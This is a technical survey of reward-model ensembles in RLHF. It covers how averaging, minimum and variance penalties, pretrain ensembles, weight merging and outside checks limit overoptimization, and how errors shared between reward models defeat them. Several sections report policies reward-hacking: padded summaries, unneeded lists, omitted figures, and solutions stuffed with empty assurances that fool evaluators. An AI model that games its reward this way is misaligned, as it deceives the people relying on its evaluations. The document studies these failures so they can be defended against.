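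The last two rules subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ times the standard deviation or the variance, where a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. In this example, A wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.06 for the standard deviation or 0.03 for the variance, so almost any penalty reverses the choice. The effect of the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. A $\lambda$ that works for one set of reward models may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

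Penalizing disagreement helps only if the reward models disagree more about responses with larger errors. If the errors were equally variable for every response, the spread of five scores would still differ between responses by chance, and subtracting that spread would only add noise to the ranking.

### From choosing questions to resisting overoptimization

Ensembles of reward models are older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They trained an ensemble of reward models, each on its own bootstrap sample of the comparisons, so each model was trained without about 37% of them. They normalized each model's scores separately and then averaged them.

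Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most, chosen from a large number of pairs. They call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse. Their experiments don't show how well an ensemble alone resists exploitation, because people kept judging new clips during training. They credit this continuing feedback with preventing the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

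In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language-model training. They adapted the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Their preference data covered 46,000 prompts, and in one version they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

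They trained five proxy reward models on identical data, so the seed changed only the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the training pairs. This is a fine-tune ensemble, whose members share one pretrained model. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, they gave every member all the data, because a model trained on less data predicts held-out preferences less well.

For best-of-n, they sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt and used proxies with 44 million parameters. Compared with the average single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%). These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is 75%, but if every score were 1 point higher, the same rise would be 21%. The shape of the curves is more informative, because it shows that the gold score didn't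 decline under the minimum or the variance penalty but did decline under the mean with noisy labels.

With PPO, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest, with no notable loss in gold score. Policies trained against a single proxy reward model with noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. Both ensemble methods therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before its quality declined.

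Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the reward models during PPO to test whether exploitation increases the spread of their scores. With noisy labels, the variance among the five members rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, so the policy was evidently moving toward responses on which they disagreed. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance rose by only about 20%. Because the penalty directly optimizes for low variance, only the gold scores show that the responses were also better.

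Ensembles of four or five reward models usually performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The formula for averaging predicts a smoother improvement, since the share of idiosyncratic variance that remains falls from 33% with three members to 25% with four and 20% with five. The jump between three and four may partly reflect which reward models happened to be in the ensemble. The main PPO comparison used three policy seeds and most of the others used one, so the experiment gives little information about how much the results would vary with newly trained ensembles.

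### Sharing a pretrained model

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether different pretraining seeds make an ensemble more useful. They compared fine-tune ensembles with pretrain ensembles, whose members start from separately pretrained models. Both types had five members. On TL;DR, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean as the combination rule, the larger T5 evaluator preferred the best-of-n summary to one from the original policy at these rates:

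| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90% |

The pretrain ensemble lost about a third fewer comparisons than a single model, and the fine-tune ensemble achieved 43% of that improvement. About 11% of the score variance in these reward models came from the reward-training seed and 13% from the pretraining seed. Because the members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretrained model, averaging them reduces only the variation from reward training, which is 46% of the two combined. This is close to the 43% observed, though the comparison is rough because win rates don't rise in proportion to a reduction in error. Both results indicate that a shared pretrained model limits what an ensemble can correct.

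The ensembles also did better when a separate language model that hadn't been trained on the preference data judged them. In best-of-n, single reward models did significantly worse than the ensembles on both TL;DR and Helpfulness. The pretrain ensemble's advantage over the fine-tune ensemble was significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness. An earlier study by Gleave and Irving (2022) had reported negative results for reward-model ensembles and suggested that the shared pretrained model was the cause.

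In reinforcement learning, pretrain ensembles gave higher evaluator scores for a given KL divergence than fine-tune ensembles or single models. With a weak KL penalty, the evaluator score sometimes fell while the training objective was still rising. This was most common with single models and frequent with fine-tune ensembles. It was rare with pretrain ensembles and happened only when they used the smallest reward models. On XSum/NLI, both types of ensemble helped only a little.

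How the reward models were combined mattered less than which ones were combined. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Cautious rules were slightly better than the mean only for the smaller reward models on TL;DR.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that even pretrain ensembles only reduce it. Their results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. Both studies found that ensembles outperform single models, and Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty as well as an ensemble to prevent overoptimization with PPO. The type of ensemble can't explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, because their ensembles had less diverse members.

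The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. In the synthetic experiment, the gold model's score defined quality. If the gold model and the proxies all overrated long responses, the extra length would have counted as an improvement. The reversed labels were also chosen at random, so they didn't consistently favor any kind of response. Human annotators can consistently prefer superficial features, and every ensemble member trained on their choices may learn the same preference, which averaging can't remove.

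The two studies also optimized their policies differently. Coste and colleagues recorded the gold score and KL divergence over 3,000 PPO steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL penalty until it had roughly converged. They point out that a policy still in training may not have reached the highest reward available at its KL divergence, so it may not have fully exploited the reward model. Neither study varied the labels and the length of training separately, so the relative importance of these two factors is unknown.

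### Cheaper ensembles

An ordinary ensemble of $k$ models needs $k$ times the memory and computation to score a response. In *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025), a single reward model with 1.1 billion parameters took about an hour to train and scored a batch of 32 responses in 382 milliseconds. An ensemble of four took about four hours to train and 1,544 milliseconds to score a batch. RLHF as a whole slows down by less than a factor of four, because it also includes generating the responses and updating the policy. A pretrain ensemble takes far more computation, since it requires several pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, but most developers have only one pretrained model of the kind they want to use.

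Cheaper designs share more of the network between members, which makes shared errors more likely.

| Design | What can differ between members | Passes per response | Measures disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | The whole network, including its pretraining | $k$ | Yes |
| Fine-tune ensemble | Changes made in reward training | $k$ | Yes |
| LoRA ensemble | Small adapters and the scoring layer | $k$ | Yes |
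| Shared backbone | Scoring layers only | 1 | Yes |
| Weight averaging | Changes made in reward training, until the merge | 1 | No |
| Merged experts | Copies of some layers, until the merge | 1 | No |

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one language model as a shared backbone to process the response. A separate linear layer for each ensemble member turns the result into a score, and the system takes the minimum. Extra members add almost no computation, but they all receive the same internal representation of the response. If the backbone represents a confident wrong answer and a confident right one in the same way, each scoring layer will give both answers the same score, and all the members will share the error.

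The members of a LoRA ensemble can differ throughout the network. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000 weights to the original 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Adapters save memory but little scoring time, because each one changes the calculations inside the network and so needs its own pass. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) adds a training term that makes the adapters more diverse. But adapters with different weights can still make the same errors, and all of them depend on the same pretrained model. Fu and Xue cite a comparison by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which LoRA ensembles limited reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers, as one would expect from the adapters' greater freedom to differ.

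WARM (weight averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the members' weights instead of their scores:

$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

Averaging the members' weights produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member. If the members' weights are close together, the score changes almost linearly between them, and the merged network's score is close to the average of their scores. The members normally need to share a pretrained model for this to work. Two separately pretrained networks may use different internal units for the same job. If the first unit detects length in one network and factual detail in the other, averaging produces a unit that detects neither well. Weight averaging therefore can't easily use the more diverse members of a pretrain ensemble. It also gives only one score per response, so the cautious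 rules can't be applied.

Fu and Xue create the diversity inside one network. They copy its feed-forward layers to make eight initially identical experts. One expert processes every token, and a router selects among the other seven. After training the network on preference data, they merge the experts into ordinary layers using learned weights. The always-active expert keeps 75% of the weight in the merged model, which leaves less than 4% on average for each of the others.

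They compared policies trained with this reward model and policies trained with ensembles of four, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The version that routed each token to six experts won more comparisons than it lost against all three ensembles, by 4.4 percentage points against the mean, 10.2 against the variance penalty and 16.8 against the minimum. The version with four experts lost to the mean by 5.3 points but beat the other two. These results suggest that the mean was the best of the three ensemble rules, which agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' findings.

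Some of the baselines in the accuracy tests look faulty because they did worse than guessing, which would give 50%. An ordinary reward model identified the preferred response in 44.6% of helpfulness pairs, and one built on a different pretrained model did so in 38.6% of harmlessness pairs. Large improvements over these baselines are therefore weak evidence for the method.

Developers can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant approach but lists several alternatives. One is the Laplace approximation, which estimates how much a single model's weights could change while the model still fits the data. Another is to train the reward model to output a variance with each score. That variance captures noise in people's judgments, so it could be low for a strange response that the model confidently overrates.

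### Using disagreement to limit the policy update

A penalty on disagreement changes the score of a response. Banerjee and colleagues leave the score unchanged and make the KL penalty depend on the uncertainty. Their variance-aware version of PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat R(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\hat R$ is the ensemble's mean score and $\sigma^2$ its variance. Raising the probability of a response costs more if the members disagree about it. The best policy has the form

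$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y) - \mu(x)}{\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

with $\mu(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The solution that Banerjee and colleagues state omits $\mu(x)$, which would make the policy depend on the arbitrary offset in the scores. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and have the same mean score, but their variances are 1 and 4. The best policy gives them probabilities of 74% and 26%, so it prefers the response on which the members agree.

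In the simulation with three possible responses, following the estimated scores did worse than random choice 39% of the time. Taking the variances into account reduced this to 0.15%. The researchers then trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this method, using the ten scoring layers on one network as the ensemble, and compared them with the 80 trained with ordinary PPO.

| | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
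|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation between policies | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Policies no better than the starting model | 29% | 5% |

The methods differed significantly in spread and in the share of failures, but not in mean reward. With 80 policies per method, the comparison gives unusually strong evidence about run-to-run variance. The evidence that the ensemble's disagreement caused the improvement is weaker. The ten layers' scores for preferred responses had a variance of about 3 to 14, and the objective multiplies the KL penalty by this variance, so variance-aware PPO probably had a much stronger penalty overall. A comparison with ordinary PPO under an equally strong but uniform penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from treating uncertain responses differently.

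Banerjee and colleagues' other experiments used larger policies but no ensemble. Instead, a language model gave each response a range of plausible scores, and the width of the range determined the variance. Uncertainty varied less between responses when the scoring scale was narrowed from 1–100 to 1–10. Variance between policies was 4.5 times as high with ordinary PPO as with the variance-aware method on the wider scale, and 1.8 times as high on the narrower one. This is consistent with the idea that a penalty helps most when uncertainty differs between responses.

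### Ensembles compared with new preference data

The language-model experiments described so far used preferences collected before the policy was trained. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimize the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of reusing the earlier data and reward models over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ran almost every configuration with eight seeds.

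The ensembles combined the reward models from successive rounds, so their members differed in training data as well as seed. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights did much better than using the latest reward model alone. Training one new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

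By the fourth round, both approaches had used the same roughly 4,000 preference labels, but the ensemble divided them among four reward models, while the best method trained one model on all of them. The early reward models also weren't trained on the kinds of responses that later policies produced, so their scores for those responses may add more error than information. Wolf and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that combining reward models trained on the same data with different seeds would fail.

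With reward models of 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum improved more than any other method and came close to the single model trained on all the data. The larger models may have extrapolated better to responses from other rounds, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Every method still showed some overoptimization after four rounds.

New data can also correct errors that all the reward models share, which an ensemble can't do. If every member overrates long responses, the policy will produce more of them, and annotators can then mark them as worse. The disadvantage is that this requires more human judgments. Wolf and colleagues avoided that by using the gold model instead.

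### The cost of caution

The extra computation for an ensemble could instead go into a larger reward model. A fair test of five proxies with 44 million parameters each would compare them with one model of 220 million. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles also helped when each member was larger, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but this doesn't show whether an ensemble or a single larger model makes better use of the same computation. They argue that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes less computation than pretraining a larger one. That argument is weaker for developers who can download a larger pretrained model, and it doesn't apply to pretrain ensembles.

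Cautious rules may also reject good responses. Reward models' scores vary for unfamiliar responses, some of which are better than anything in the preference data. Suppose five models each give a conventional response a score of 2.0, and give a new kind of response 4.5, 1.5, 3.5, 2.0 and 3.5. Suppose also that the new response's true quality is 3.0, which equals its mean score. The mean and the median rank the new response above the conventional one, but the minimum (1.5) and the mean minus the standard deviation (1.9) rank it below. Subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 2.4, which still ranks it above.

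Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum score can reduce performance because it is so conservative. This could explain its weak results in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments and in Fu and Xue's comparison, although neither study checked whether the rejected responses were good. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports another possible drawback of conservatism, that policies trained more conservatively on fixed preference data were more prone to reward hacking in later online training. Those policies were conservative in that they stayed close to a reference model, so the result doesn't directly apply to penalties on disagreement between reward models.

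The usual alternative to penalizing disagreement among the reward models is a strong KL penalty. This can suppress more good responses, because it also discourages moves toward responses that all the reward models correctly rate highly, which a disagreement penalty does not. This difference may explain why Coste and colleagues could use a KL coefficient one-twentieth as large with a cautious ensemble.

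Developers can also ask people to judge the responses on which the ensemble's members disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips. If people judge a new kind of response to be good, retraining on their judgments can stop the reward models from penalizing it. This works only for responses on which the members disagree, and the most disputed responses aren't always the most useful to label. On some tasks, this method made performance worse.

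## Errors that every reward model in the ensemble shares

Averaging reward models, penalizing their disagreement and asking people about disputed responses all depend on the models making different mistakes. To find mistakes that the models share, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the original preference data with the outputs of policies trained against pretrain ensembles. They identified five large differences that the ensembles did not prevent.

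### Reward hacks that survived pretrain ensembles

The reward models in this comparison had 770 million parameters, and the ensemble's reward was their mean score. The researchers also trained a policy against each member alone.

| Task | Outputs after reinforcement learning | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | About 50% of answers contain a list | About 8%, in preferred and rejected answers alike |
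| TL;DR | Summaries are twice as long | Preferred summaries are slightly longer |
| TL;DR | Overlap with the original post doubles | Preferred summaries copy slightly more |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries are shorter | None (labels on single examples) |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries contain fewer numbers | None (labels on single examples) |

An easy way for a summary to stay consistent with an article is to leave out details it could get wrong, such as figures. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the XSum/NLI reward models led their policies to the same simple strategy of writing short summaries, which would explain why ensembles helped so little on that task.

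Lists are the clearest error, because annotators showed no overall preference for them. Annotators did slightly prefer longer summaries with more copying, but the TL;DR models extended that preference far beyond the range of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the changes, and some users may like lists. The evidence that the changes are errors is that the outputs moved so far from anything the annotators had endorsed.

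An ensemble can reward a hack even if only some of its members do. The share of answers with lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. If three models add 1 point for a list and two add nothing, the mean rises by 0.6 points and the median by 1.

### Why models agree far from their training data

Ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well for close comparisons, but they underestimate it for examples unlike the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that optimization moves the policy toward such examples, where all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

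Suppose that summaries in the preference data lie within one standard deviation of the average length, and that annotators prefer the longer ones. Five reward models learn to add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points per standard deviation of length. For a summary six standard deviations above the average, their scores have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.42. A cautious rule that subtracts one standard deviation of the scores from their mean gives 5.58, which removes only 7% of the reward for padding. The penalty would have to be about 14 times as strong to remove the incentive.

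The data determine the slope precisely, but no pair shows whether people stop wanting more length after one standard deviation. More pairs of the same kind would bring the five slopes closer together and make the models agree even more about the padded summary.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among the members of an ensemble indicates where the ensemble is wrong. They built every reward model from the same pretrained model, which had 417 million parameters in the main experiments. Each member had its own randomly initialized scoring layer and was trained on a random half of the comparisons between summaries.

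Gleave and Irving first used disagreement among the ensemble's members for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. From every 16 randomly drawn comparisons, the algorithm chose the one on which the members' predictions varied most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons, and two other selection rules did no better. Gleave and Irving note that a similar method had improved efficiency on about three quarters of the tasks in Christiano and colleagues' experiments with games and simulated robots.

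The failure could mean that the uncertainty estimates were poor, or that random selection was hard to beat on this dataset. To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities, which let them measure the error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They note that even at this peak, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variance in error.

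That figure makes the estimates look worse than they may be. Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty predicts only the typical size of an error, not the size of each one. Suppose errors are normally distributed with exactly known variances, and these variances typically differ by a factor of about three between comparisons (the logarithm of the variance has a standard deviation of 1). The correlation between the logarithms of the variance and the squared error would then be

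$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi^2/2}} \approx 0.41$$

The observed 0.36 is therefore compatible with fairly good estimates if the comparisons were similarly uncertain. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model, but they didn't train an ensemble with separately pretrained members to check. Eisenstein and colleagues later got better results with ensembles of separately pretrained members, which supports this explanation. Gleave and Irving also speculate that thousands of members might be enough. Adding members would make the measured disagreement more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect any error that all members share.

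### The effective number of models

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula from survey statistics to show how shared error limits an ensemble. Let each of $J$ reward models have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. The variance of the average error is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

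$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

This matches the earlier formula for shared and idiosyncratic error, with a shared variance of $\rho\sigma^2$ and an idiosyncratic variance of $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. An ensemble of independent models would have the same variance if it contained

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

members. As $J$ grows, this effective number approaches $1/\rho$.

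| Error correlation | Effective number, 5 models | Effective number, 20 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, an ensemble of five is equivalent to 1.5 independent models, and an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most 1.7. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would help much more than adding 15 models.

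The formula uses the correlation between the models' errors, not their scores. Assuming that quality and error have equal variance, the earlier estimates for the 3-billion-parameter TL;DR models put this correlation at about 0.52 with different pretraining seeds and 0.77 with the same seed. Five models would then be equivalent to about 1.6 independent models in a pretrain ensemble and 1.2 in a fine-tune ensemble.

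### Why agreement can't rule out an error

Suppose five reward models all give a response a score of 2.5 when it deserves 0.5. Every model overrates it by 2 points, but the disagreement between them is zero. The mean, median and minimum are all 2.5, just as they would be if 2.5 were the correct score.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Leaving aside offsets, write model $j$'s score as $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is true quality and $e_j$ is the model's error. Take any function $h$ of the responses that averages zero for each prompt, and define

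$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

The scores stay the same, since $q' + e_j' = q + e_j$. Different values of the true quality therefore fit the scores equally well, and a researcher cannot tell from the scores alone which is correct. Assuming a structure for the errors can resolve this, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption.

Disagreement also doesn't show how much error remains after averaging. If the models have equal offsets, the expected variance of their scores for one response is

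$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

When the models in an ensemble disagree less, their average may have become either more or less reliable. For five models with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the disagreement is 0.64 and the average's error variance is 0.36. The disagreement would fall to 0.32 if each model's error variance fell to 0.5 and the correlation stayed the same, and the average's error variance would then fall to 0.18. The disagreement would also fall to 0.32 if the correlation rose to 0.6 and each model's error variance stayed at 1, but the average's error variance would then rise to 0.68.

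### A bound for choosing among candidates

Afrin and Shihab also derive how much shared error can harm best-of-n. Their theorem assumes that the scores are on a common scale, that the candidates come from a declared distribution, and that the errors average zero for each prompt once any constant offsets are removed. It also assumes that the errors are jointly sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than a normal distribution with a specified covariance would allow. If $v$ is the variance that this normal distribution gives the average error, the best-scoring of $K$ candidates satisfies

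$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{lost quality}] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

Overstatement is the winner's score minus its true quality, leaving out any offset. Lost quality is how much worse the winner is than the best of the $K$ candidates.

For five models with an error variance of 1 and 64 candidates, the bound on overstatement is 1.73 when the correlation between the models' errors is 0.2, and 2.38 when it is 0.6. The bounds on lost quality are 3.46 and 4.76. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, choosing a candidate at random loses 2.34 on average, so an ensemble could satisfy either bound on lost quality and still do worse than chance. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the lost quality never exceeded 12% of the bound. The theorem is more useful for showing how risk depends on correlation and the amount of search than for certifying a particular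 ensemble.

Its assumption about large errors may also fail where reward hacking is worst. In the earlier example, a flaw that adds 10 points to one response in 1,000 almost always decides the winner among 5,000 candidates but raises the error variance by only 0.1. A version for adaptive search requires the same limit on errors to hold after every earlier result. Afrin and Shihab state that this version doesn't cover policy training where that condition can fail, so neither version gives a general guarantee for PPO.

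### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured errors in ensembles of up to four public reward models, choosing among up to 32 responses from two small language models. They measured quality with a reward model from the Llama family. The four-member ensemble contained two models based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. On 200 test prompts, these four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single DeBERTa model, the ensemble reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

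The estimate of 1.5 could be too low, because any error in the quality measure looks like an error shared by all the models. Suppose four reward models have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the quality measure also has an error variance of 1. Each model's apparent error then has a variance of 2, and the apparent errors of any two models have a covariance of 1. Their apparent correlation is 0.5, so the four independent models seem to be worth only 1.6 independent models.

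Afrin and Shihab show that a second quality measure removes this bias if its errors are independent of the first measure's and of the models'. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and measurement noise of 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one measure and 0.623 with two. When the measures were real reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two good measures should correlate positively, so at least one of them probably measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts.

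A further audit avoided this difficulty by using grade-school mathematics problems with known correct answers. It generated 32 candidates for each of 120 test problems, and at least one was correct for about 37% of problems. Selecting by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model and 10.8% for the minimum score. None of the other rules differed significantly from the mean. The five-model ensemble was 2.8 percentage points better than a single model on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The model that generated the candidates solved only 3% of its attempts, so these comparisons depend on a few problems, and results could differ for a stronger model.

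### Whether different model families make different errors

The members of a pretrain ensemble still share a data source and an architecture. Models from different companies should differ more, but they can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed.

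Random picking is a low baseline for how often models make the same error, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of errors and the others 15% each, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 54% of the time, compared with 33% under random picking. The cause of this agreement makes little difference to an ensemble, since its members still support the same wrong answer.

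Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. For models from different families, the correlation was 0.389, only 0.047 lower than for models from the same family. Using just the best model from each family reduced the equivalent number of independent models to 1.9. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

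Hard or ambiguous questions could explain some of the correlation, but even where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was only 2.7. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the effective number was 2.0. Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 for human panels, but that comparison favors people because the human majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most annotators share isn't counted as an error.

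The correlation is even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the randomness of the events themselves. Two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 60% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens.

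These studies tested models that answer questions or follow evaluation instructions, while an RLHF ensemble consists of models trained to output scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five trained reward models built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with uncertainty, so averaging their scores would preserve this bias. However, the older DeBERTa model favored long answers while several newer models penalized them, so averaging could cancel part of the length bias. Three of the five came from one developer's training pipeline, so the group is less diverse than its base models suggest.

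Mixing model families is therefore worth trying, but a developer shouldn't assume that the families' errors are independent. Mixing them also doesn't correct annotators' biases in the preference data.

### Limiting movement toward shared errors

A stronger KL penalty limits the effect of an error even when all the reward models share it. Suppose the starting policy uses lists in 8% of answers, and the reward models add the same bonus $s$ to every list but otherwise score all answers equally. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{s/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Lists reach 50% of answers when $s/\lambda = 2.44$. Doubling the penalty from that point lowers their share to 23%, and keeping it at 10% requires ten times the original penalty.

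If clearer explanations earned the bonus instead of lists, the stronger KL penalty would reduce the share of clearer explanations by just as much. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore treat the penalty as a complement to better reward models.

They suggest studying uncertainty measures that grow with distance from the preference data. One candidate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar scores. With a single training example and no noise, a common version gives an input at distance $d$ an uncertainty of

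$$1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. The uncertainty is 0.22 at half this distance, 0.63 at the full distance and 0.98 at twice the distance. A summary far longer than any in the data would therefore have an uncertain score even if five reward models agreed on it.

This approach assumes that errors grow with distance from the training data, instead of assuming that models err differently. It doesn't measure the error itself, so it would also penalize unusual responses that are good. The result also depends on how the system measures distance. If its internal representation barely encodes length, it will place a padded summary close to the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues proposed such measures for future work but did not test them.

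### Checks from outside the ensemble

Information from outside the ensemble can reveal a shared error directly. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, compared using such information with adding more evaluators. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluating language model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct.

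Averaging the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The policy found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, so the ensemble was not fully separate from it.

Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it for 1% led to only a slight decline. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few answers were enough. For example, if a misleading phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward rises by 0.095. But if an evaluator that has been shown the answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001 for a wrong solution, the reward is −6.9. When the evaluator is shown answers for 10% of problems, the average loss from a misleading wrong solution is about eight times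 the average gain. At 1%, the loss is slightly smaller than the gain, so protection should be weaker.

The experiment shows that a few reliable checks can help more than adding several evaluators, at least in mathematics. Summaries and advice have no single correct answer to show the evaluator. Human labels can be used instead, as in iterated RLHF, but new annotators may share the earlier annotators' preferences. If both groups prefer confident answers, the new labels will reinforce the error.

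Once a shared bias is known, developers can sometimes remove it from the reward models. Fein and colleagues computed the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of hedged and direct answers, then removed that direction from the representations before the model computed its score. This substantially reduced the preference for direct answers in all five models. The method worked less well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), which they couldn't reduce to a single direction.

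Developers would first need to find the bias by checking some responses that all the reward models rate highly, because labeling only disputed responses won't reveal it. If 5% of those highly rated responses share a flaw, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed response. Once half of a policy's answers have the flaw, as with the lists, a reviewer who can recognize it has a 97% chance of finding it in a random sample of five.
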